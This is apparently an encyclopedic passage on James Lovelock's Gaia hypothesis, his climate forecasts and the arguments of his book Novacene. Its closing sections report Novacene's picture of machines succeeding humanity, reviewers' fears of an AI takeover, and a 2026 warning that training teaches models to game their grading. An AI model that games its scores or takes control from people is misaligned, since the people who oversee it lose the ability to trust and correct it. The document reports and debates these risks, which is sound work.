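Lovelock and his former student Andrew Watson showed in 1983 that this can happen in a mathematical model. Their imaginary planet has no greenhouse gases, and its only living things are black and white daisies. The ground has an albedo of 0.5, the black daisies 0.25 and the white ones 0.75. If the incoming sunlight, *F*, is 917 watts per square metre, the bare planet absorbs half of it and settles at 300 K, or about 27 °C.

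Both kinds of daisy grow at a rate

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *t*)²,

where *t* is the temperature of their own patch in degrees Celsius. Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C. If *x* is the fraction of the planet that is still bare, the area under each colour grows when *x*β is greater than the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3, and shrinks when it is smaller. Patches lighter than the planet's average are cooler than average, by about two degrees for every 0.1 of albedo, and darker patches are warmer.

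When a few seeds sprout on the bare planet, the first white daisies are five degrees cooler than their surroundings, at about 22 °C, and grow at almost the maximum rate. The first black ones are at 32 °C and grow at only 70 per cent of that rate, so the white daisies spread faster. If white daisies alone covered a fifth of the planet, the average albedo would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. The planet would absorb 413 watts per square metre and cool to about 19 °C. The white patches would then be at 15 °C, which is too cold for them to grow well, while a black patch would be at 25 °C. Black daisies would then grow faster and warm the planet as they spread. The two colours eventually settle with white on about 40 per cent of the planet, black on 27 per cent, and an average temperature of 22 °C.

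If the star becomes 20 per cent brighter, a bare planet heats up to 41 °C. With daisies, the white ones spread to cover 58 per cent of the planet, the black ones shrink to 10 per cent, and the temperature falls slightly, to 20 °C. The daisies can control the temperature only until the star reaches about 1.56 times its original brightness. Then even the white ones get too hot and die out, and the temperature jumps from about 31 °C to more than 60 °C.

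Each colour of daisy spreads when it benefits the flowers that have it, and the planet's temperature changes as a result. No daisy makes any sacrifice, so Daisyworld refutes the claim that natural selection among individuals could never lead to planetary regulation.

Daisyworld gets this result from convenient assumptions. A white daisy cools itself and the planet at once, so the trait that helps the flower also helps the climate. Andrew Wood and colleagues, reviewing the model in 2008, called this a special case that is not very common in nature. An alga that gives off a cooling gas, for example, is no cooler than its neighbours. Watson and Lovelock also tried a variation in which white clouds form over the warm black patches, so that both colours cool the planet. The black daisies drove out the white ones and still held the temperature steady, though colder than is best for growth.

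The daisies' preferred temperature is also fixed. In 1998 David Robertson and Jennifer Robinson let the daisies evolve to suit whatever temperature they experienced, and the regulation largely disappeared. Lovelock and Tim Lenton, another of his students, replied that real organisms can adapt only within limits. That is true, but the limits are wide, since some microbes grow below freezing and others above 100 °C. Later versions with grey daisies, rabbits and foxes also kept a steady temperature. We can't learn from any of these models whether the Earth has feedbacks of this kind, or how strong they are. Margulis disliked computer models of life in general and preferred to look for evidence of Gaia in mud.

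### Plankton and clouds

The best-known candidate for a real feedback came from Lovelock's work on sulphur. In 1971 he found that samples from an Irish beach gave off large amounts of dimethyl sulphide, a gas that some marine algae produce. He and a student, Robert Maggs, then found it in every seawater sample from the *Shackleton* voyage. In 1987 Lovelock, Robert Charlson, Meinrat Andreae and Stephen Warren proposed in *Nature* that the gas helps to control the climate, an idea known as the CLAW hypothesis after their initials.

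In the air, dimethyl sulphide turns into tiny sulphate particles, on which water vapour condenses. When there are more particles, the same amount of cloud water forms more and smaller droplets, which together reflect more sunlight. If plankton give off more gas when the sea is warmer or sunnier, the brighter clouds will cool it again. Charlson and his co-authors estimated that doubling the number of particles would roughly cancel the warming from doubling carbon dioxide. The compound from which the gas forms helps the algae cope with salt, so they benefit from making it regardless of its effect on the climate.

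The proposal prompted much research and won its authors a World Meteorological Organization prize in 1988. Later work has supported the chemistry, but not the claim that plankton regulate the climate. Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates reviewed the evidence in *Nature* in 2011 and concluded that sea spray and organic matter supply many of the particles, and that each link in the chain responds too weakly to the one before for plankton to control the climate in this way. Even the direction of the first link is uncertain. A warmer sea surface mixes less with nutrient-rich deep water, so warming may mean fewer plankton and less cloud, a possibility Lovelock later took seriously.

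### How much does life regulate?

The Earth scientist James Kirchner told a 1988 conference of the American Geophysical Union that the Gaia hypothesis was several hypotheses. Lovelock had at various times claimed that life strongly influences the environment, that it stabilises the environment, and that it makes the environment as good as possible for living things. Kirchner later called the more modest versions weak Gaia and the more ambitious ones strong Gaia. The distinction was useful because evidence for the first claim had often been taken as support for the others. Hardly anyone now disputes that life strongly influences the environment, but the claim that it makes conditions ideal is barely testable unless someone specifies which organisms they are ideal for.

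The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell reviewed the evidence in his book *On Gaia* (2013) and rejected the hypothesis. He argued that ice ages are too cold and dry to be good for life as a whole, and that plants and plankton over much of the world are short of usable nitrogen although the air is mostly nitrogen. The climate has also been less steady than Lovelock supposed, with at least two periods when ice covered nearly the whole planet. Tyrrell preferred the view that life and its environment evolve together, with no tendency towards regulation.

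Luck may also partly explain the puzzle Lovelock started from, why the Earth has stayed habitable for so long, since we could not exist on a planet that had frozen or boiled. In 2020 Tyrrell simulated 100,000 imaginary planets with randomly chosen climate feedbacks, running each one 100 times over three billion years. About 9 per cent stayed habitable in at least one run, and most of those failed in more than half of their runs.

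Another answer to the puzzle is the weathering of rock. Carbon dioxide dissolved in rain slowly breaks down silicate rock, and the carbon ends up in limestone on the sea floor until volcanoes return it to the air. Weathering is faster in a warmer climate, so warming removes carbon dioxide and cooling lets it build up. In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) included this cycle in a simulation of a lifeless Earth, from core to atmosphere, over 4.5 billion years under a brightening Sun. The average temperature stayed between 12 and 24 °C throughout. At the end, 17 of the 19 properties they compared, from carbon dioxide to the size of the inner core, matched those of the preindustrial Earth, and the other two came close.

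This is strong evidence that a planet like ours does not need life to stay habitable, though some of the match comes from tuning. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues adjusted the clouds until the final temperature was right, which left cloud over 8 per cent of the planet, compared with 67 per cent on the real Earth. The steadiness of the climate along the way is more impressive than the final temperature. The researchers also accept that life may help keep a planet habitable. In simulations by other groups, microbes sometimes prevented a planet from becoming too hot or too cold.

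How life might help is still unsettled. *Biotic Control of Earth's Climate* (2025) argues that living things may have moved the climate towards the conditions that suit them best. Plants take up carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, and release water vapour, which warms it. They also bring more rain, which speeds up weathering. The net effect depends on the balance between these processes and does not necessarily favour the plants.

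The biologists' objection has also weakened, partly because Doolittle came to think that selection can act on what persists as well as on what reproduces. The nitrogen cycle, for example, has lasted some 2.7 billion years, although the species that run it have changed many times. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, sets out when a single system with no offspring can build up adaptations. Its features must vary, some of its states must last longer than others, and each new state must keep most of what came before.

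Arthur illustrates this with a lock of 23 letter wheels. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to find the right phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the correct letter, ten minutes is enough, even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces.

This is a good answer to Dawkins's point that there is only one Earth. But a planet that lasts a long time is not necessarily good for life, since a frozen or sterile one can also last a very long time. A single Earth also cannot recover from a change that kills everything. Arthur cautions that a possible explanation of this kind may still be wrong. Weak Gaia is plausible on the present evidence, and probably true of some periods. The strong claim of the 1974 paper, that life as a whole keeps the planet habitable, has little support.

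### Shell and climate denial

Aronowsky argues that Shell's money shaped Gaia, and that Gaia made thinkable a form of climate denial in which the planet can absorb whatever industry emits. In 1970 Lovelock proposed that Shell fund a search for natural sources of haze, which led him to study algae. The following year he wrote that their sulphur looked like a "regulatory response" to the burning of fuel, since haze cools the planet and carbon dioxide warms it. He suggested that combustion gases might be the least harmful of humanity's major disturbances, and took comfort from the peppered moth, which had darkened to match sooty trees. He advised Shell to be wary of reports that blamed industry for newly found pollutants. In 1975 he presented Gaia to the readers of *New Scientist* in an article with Sidney Epton, a Shell manager, and he used similar reasoning to defend CFCs. Twenty years later,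 an oil company assured readers in an advertisement that nature had "learned to cope".

Lovelock warned Shell about the climate dangers of fossil fuels as early as 1966, as Mother Jones reports, but he was mainly worried about cooling. In his report of June 1966, which may be a different document from the note with the Gaia idea, he attributed the warming before 1940 to carbon dioxide and the cooling since then to haze, both from burning fuel. He feared runaway cooling as snow spread and reflected more sunlight, though he noted that this would at least help sales of heating fuel. He called it almost certain that the climate was getting worse and probable that fuel was to blame. Rothschild, who had commissioned the report, told him not to discuss the subject with "non-Shell people".

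Aronowsky is persuasive about the 1970s, when Shell paid for some of the research that Lovelock used as evidence for Gaia, and he drew conclusions from it that suited Shell but turned out to be wrong. She goes too far in saying that claims about a self-healing planet would have been incoherent without Gaia. People believed in the balance of nature long before Lovelock, and an advertiser in 1995 could have appealed to it without him. Lovelock also did not always offer Gaia as reassurance, and at a climate conference in the 1970s he stressed that it did not mean we could leave nature to solve our problems. Aronowsky does not accuse him of inventing the hypothesis to order, and notes that it came years before scientists agreed on global warming. The fairest criticism is that for some years he wrote as though the feedbacks were strong enough for the planet to heal itself, though he had no measurement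 of their strength.

### Prizes and honours

Official recognition for this work came late. In 1990 Lovelock received the Heineken Prize for environmental sciences and became a CBE. He won the Volvo Environment Prize in 1996 and the Blue Planet Prize in 1997, the latter for his detector and measurements as well as Gaia. The Queen made him a Companion of Honour in 2003, and in 2006 the Geological Society of London gave him the Wollaston Medal, its highest award.

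Lovelock's state honours recognised his career as a whole, and no prize jury had to decide whether life regulates the climate. The Wollaston Medal comes closest to an endorsement of Gaia, because the Geological Society gave it partly for that work. By then, as Clarke and Dutreuil describe, Gaia had helped to inspire Earth system science, which studies air, water, rock and life together. Climate modellers who had once used only physics were also including living things. A geologist could credit Lovelock with that change and still think that the weathering of rock was mainly what kept the Earth from freezing or boiling.

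## Climate warnings and Novacene, 2004–2022

In the 1970s Lovelock thought that the Earth's feedbacks could offset much of the damage from industry, but by 2004 he feared that they were adding to it. When Arctic ice melts, the darker sea beneath it absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, and he expected the loss of the Amazon forest to speed up the warming too. In *Nuclear power is the only green solution*, published in The Independent in May 2004, Lovelock (2004) compared this to a fire lit for warmth that has spread to the furniture. The article was the first of several climate warnings that he partly took back in 2012. In his last book, he expected machines to deal with the problem.

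### Nuclear power

Lovelock's main argument for nuclear power was that time was short. He wrote that wind, tides and water might become our main sources of energy in fifty years, but that we could not wait that long. He also argued that growing crops for fuel would take land the Earth needed to regulate itself. Nuclear power was available immediately, and he considered it the safest energy source. He called himself a Green and begged his friends in the movement to drop their "wrongheaded objection" to it.

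Indymedia UK (2004) reprinted answers from two environmental groups. Stephen Tindale of Greenpeace UK agreed that climate change called for a drastic response, but objected to nuclear waste and the risk of accidents and terrorist attacks. Tony Juniper of Friends of the Earth said we had a duty to reduce both dangers rather than choose between them.

Lovelock was broadly right about the safety of nuclear power. For each unit of electricity, it has killed far fewer people than coal, and about as few as wind or solar. But he tended to overstate the case. In Scientific American's *"Gaia Hypothesis" Originator James Lovelock Reflects on His Career* (2014), he said that the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan had killed 26,000 people and the Fukushima nuclear accident had killed none. The earthquake and tsunami killed closer to 20,000, and the evacuation around the plant hastened about 2,000 deaths,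 though fear of radiation was arguably as much to blame for these as nuclear power.

Lovelock was wrong about which energy source would be quickest. Hinkley Point C, the first new British nuclear station since his article, won approval in 2016 and is still under construction. Wind and solar grew from well under 1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2004 to about 15 per cent in 2024, when nuclear power supplied 9 per cent.

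### Billions dead by 2100

Lovelock's most famous forecast came in January 2006, just before his book *The Revenge of Gaia*. In *The Earth is about to catch a morbid fever that may last*, Lovelock (2006) predicted that temperatures would rise this century by 8 °C in temperate regions and 5 °C in the tropics. He wrote that billions of people would die before 2100 and that the "few breeding pairs" that survived would live in the Arctic. He thought the hot period might last 100,000 years, as he believed a similar one had 55 million years ago. By 2008 he was telling the Daily Mail that floods, drought and famine would cull the world's population by 2040, according to *In the media*, a list of press coverage on his website.

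The climate scientist David Archer (2006) reviewed the book for the website RealClimate in *James Lovelock's Gloomy Vision*. He found no specific mechanism for the catastrophe, only a gut feeling and an analogy. Lovelock compared the Earth to a patient with failing kidneys, whom doctors can keep alive but not very well. He also believed that Gaia was healthiest in the ice ages, when the air held less carbon dioxide. Archer pointed out that carbon isotopes from the deep sea indicate there was less living and organic matter then than there is now. He knew of no model in which human emissions led to anything so extreme, and thought the odds of such a catastrophe were low, though not negligible.

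In the 2014 interview Lovelock explained that he had gone wrong by extending a straight line through ice-core records from Greenland and Antarctica, which show temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together. Between the last ice age and the pre-industrial period, carbon dioxide rose from about 180 to 280 parts per million and the world warmed by roughly 5 to 7 °C. By 2006 carbon dioxide had risen another 100 parts per million, to 380, so extending the line gives another 5 to 7 °C of warming. But carbon dioxide caused only part of the warming after the ice age. Huge ice sheets also melted, exposing darker ground, and the whole change took thousands of years.

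Half the Earth's surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so warming of 5 °C there and 8 °C elsewhere would average 6.5 °C. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100. Nearly 1 °C of that had already happened by 2006, so Lovelock's forecast was more than three times as high as this estimate implies.

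His forecast of billions of deaths was further off. Daniel Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated that high emissions would cause about 83 million extra deaths by 2100 through the direct effects of temperature. The estimate leaves out famine, floods and war, but they would have to be many times deadlier than the heat to bring the total into the billions. The world's population has grown by well over a billion since 2006, and the UN expects it to be about nine billion in 2040.

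Some of what he wrote has held up well. In 2004 he thought the Arctic Ocean might lose its summer ice within 30 years, and climate scientists now think this is likely to happen at least once before 2050. He also warned that haze was hiding some of the warming, and the current best estimate of the hidden amount is about 0.4 °C.

### Second thoughts

In April 2012 Lovelock told MSNBC that he had been alarmist, saying, "We were supposed to be halfway toward a frying world now." Time reported that he admitted extrapolating too far. The Conversation's *James Lovelock's climate change U-turn* quotes him as explaining that the temperature had stayed almost constant since the millennium, and that twelve years was a reasonable time to judge by.

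Climate scientists criticised Lovelock's retraction as well as his forecast. In Live Science's *'Gaia' Scientist Takes Back Climate Change Predictions*, Michael Mann welcomed him back to the mainstream but thought he had misunderstood some of the science. Kevin Trenberth said that Lovelock knew "little or nothing about climate change". Payne (2012), in *Climate change*, explained that twelve years is too short to judge the warming trend, because natural swings such as El Niño can hide it for a decade or more. Every period longer than 22 years since 1945 showed warming, and over 90 per cent of the extra heat was going into the oceans. Surface warming soon sped up, and the ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the ten hottest on record.

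By 2014 Lovelock was calling *The Revenge of Gaia* "over the top". He called forecasting from the ice-core line "a mistake we all made", though Archer's review suggests that many scientists had not made it. He added that everyone had forgotten how much heat the ocean stores. This storage delays warming but does not prevent it.

In his obituary of Lovelock for The Conversation, the ecologist Tim Flannery wrote that he had once found the warnings too gloomy, but that recent floods, fires and heatwaves had led him to give them more credit. Those events are good reasons to take climate change seriously, but they do little to support a forecast of billions of deaths.

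### From pipes to machines

In 2006 Lovelock described having to regulate the planet ourselves as "the worst form of slavery", but the next year he and Chris Rapley of the Science Museum proposed a limited form of this. Vertical pipes floating in the sea would bring up nutrients for algae, which would take carbon dioxide out of the air and perhaps help clouds to form. In 2010 he told The Guardian that humans had not evolved far enough to handle anything as complex as climate change.

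In *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014), Lovelock recommended a "sustainable retreat", in which countries would protect themselves instead of trying to stop the warming, and Britain would grow more food. He also argued that inventions had been evolving about a million times faster than living things since Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. In 2016 he told The Guardian that robots would take over before the end of the century. Mossman (2019), who interviewed him for the New Statesman, found that he now doubted whether humans could cool the planet without help from machines.

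He developed the idea in *Novacene*, which came out in July 2019, the month he turned 100. His co-author, the journalist Bryan Appleyard, wrote in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock had sent his baffled publisher a "peculiar" 55,000-word text. Appleyard spent three months shortening and organising it, and says he "added some poetry". Krzanowski (2021) suggests in a review essay, also titled *Novacene*, that the book grew out of *A Rough Ride*.

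### The argument of Novacene

Lovelock called the intelligent beings of the future cyborgs. The word usually means a mixture of human and machine, but he used it for wholly electronic beings that design themselves.

1. Life has found new uses for sunlight. Photosynthesis turned it into chemical energy. Newcomen's engine, which burned coal and so used ancient sunlight, turned it into work and began the Anthropocene, the period in which humans reshape the planet. Computers are now turning it into information, and this begins the Novacene.

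2. Machines can already teach themselves. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules, played against itself, and reached a superhuman standard at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours.

3. Something like AlphaZero will lead to cyborgs, which will design their own successors. They will think about 10,000 times faster than we do, so we will seem to them as slow as plants seem to us.

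4. Cyborgs will need a cool planet as much as we do. Lovelock put the limit for both at about 50 °C, and the Sun is slowly getting brighter.

5. Organic life helps to keep the Earth cool, so the cyborgs will protect it, and probably us with it. "Gaia will keep the peace," he wrote in a passage reprinted in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020).

The figure of 10,000 is a rough guess. Signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second in a nerve and about 200 million metres a second in a copper wire, which is two million times faster. In an extract reprinted as *James Lovelock at 100*, Lovelock wrote that cyborgs might in theory think a million times faster than humans, but he expected a smaller difference in practice.

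Lovelock thought cyborgs would need organic life "initially at least", but he did not promise that humans would last. Cyborgs might later put people on show, as Kew Gardens does with plants. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) describes how they might also replace green plants with solar-powered ones, after which the oxygen would run down and the sky would turn brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote. His response to the prospect of wholly electronic life was "so be it". Penguin Random House advertised *Novacene* as a vision of humans and AI uniting to save the Earth, which covers only the early part of his story.

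Lovelock could accept this ending because he most wanted to preserve understanding. He believed intelligence had arisen only once in the universe, since any earlier civilisation would have built cyborgs that would have spread everywhere by now, so if humans died out without successors, nobody would be left to understand anything.

### Would the cyborgs need us?

Cyborgs might need a cool Earth without needing people, since plants and plankton take up carbon dioxide without our help. Meehan Crist made this objection in *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, and wondered whether the cyborgs might keep us out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Lovelock gave a partial answer in a 2019 interview with Science Focus, where he said that humans serve Gaia more with their intelligence than with their metabolism. But he also expected cyborgs to be far more intelligent than humans.

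Cyborgs might not need plants for long. Lovelock suggested that they could cool the Earth with mirrors, and the science writer Tom Chivers, reviewing the book for UnHerd, asked what would stop them from removing the atmosphere or turning the whole planet into computer memory and processors. The limit of 50 °C is also doubtful, since computer chips often run hotter. Lovelock's better reason for the limit was that an average of 50 °C might set off a runaway greenhouse effect, but that would only give cyborgs a reason to prevent overheating by whatever means suited them.

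Timing is also a problem. The Sun brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years, which would feel like a trillion years to beings that think 10,000 times faster than humans. A quarrel over land, electricity or control of the machines could begin and end in an afternoon. Warming from fossil fuels is more urgent, but a few degrees would harm farming much more than computers.

A stronger argument for early cooperation is that machines need people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. Lovelock came close to it when he noted that nature provides no ultrafine wires of pure metal, so cyborgs could not arise without us. But this dependence protects us only until machines can do the work themselves. His comparison with plants is not very comforting either, since people visit Kew Gardens but also clear some ten million hectares of forest a year.

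According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, Lovelock thought it foolish as well as deadly to develop autonomous weapons, which choose and kill their targets without a human decision. This fits awkwardly with his general confidence about machines. The danger from such weapons depends on what people design them to do, and the need for a cool climate that humans and machines share does not remove it.

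### What the reviewers thought

Some of the warmest praise came from Lovelock's friend Gribbin. In *When Computers Rule the World*, he disclosed that he had known Lovelock for decades and written his biography, then called the book as important and accessible as anything Lovelock had written. In a *Nature* review quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, Tim Radford praised Lovelock's persuasive writing but did not say whether he thought the predictions would come true. In *The Guardian*, Steven Poole enjoyed the book's "almost absurdist optimism" but still saw reasonable cause for alarm about an AI takeover. He thought Lovelock's attack on logical reasoning was "ropey".

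Chivers and Crist both complained that the book has no references. Chivers was especially annoyed by a remark that bumblebees play football, and wrongly corrected it to honey bees. The remark referred to an experiment, published in 2017, in which researchers trained bumblebees to move a ball to a target for sugar water.

Chivers had two more serious objections. The first was that machines might be extremely capable without being conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy the understanding Lovelock hoped to pass on. Lovelock's "so be it" makes sense only if the successors have experiences worth having. The second was that Lovelock treated the outcome as inevitable. If people can still influence how AI turns out, believing they can't makes a bad result more likely.

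When the interviewer in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* asked why cyborgs should have bodies at all, Lovelock readily conceded that they might not, and said that their powers were what mattered.

### Novacene and the AI of late 2026

Lovelock was right that AI would soon help to build AI, though it does not yet do so alone. The evaluator METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with about a 50 per cent success rate, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of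 code changes. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026), in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

AlphaZero was a poor guide to how today's leading AI models would learn. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time. Few real tasks are like that. Today's models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, then improve by trial and error on tasks that people or software can score. This makes them more like AlphaGo, which started from human games, than AlphaZero. Lovelock found it almost impossible to imagine humans and cyborgs negotiating, but training on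 human writing has made it possible for people to talk to AI in ordinary language.

A shared language has not settled whether people will be safe. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reported his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. They may be wrong about the timing, but Lovelock's argument does not address their concerns, because a machine that has learned to chase scores could act to keep the planet cool and still be dangerous to people.

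No leading figure in AI research or policy seems to have taken up *Novacene* in 2025 or 2026, even though its subject has become much more pressing.

Lovelock died on 26 July 2022, his 103rd birthday, a week after Britain first recorded a temperature of 40 °C. In *A tribute to my friend James Lovelock*, Appleyard (2022) wrote that Lovelock had grown gloomier towards the end. He was appalled that people had failed to cut carbon emissions, and suspected that population growth would lead to mass starvation.
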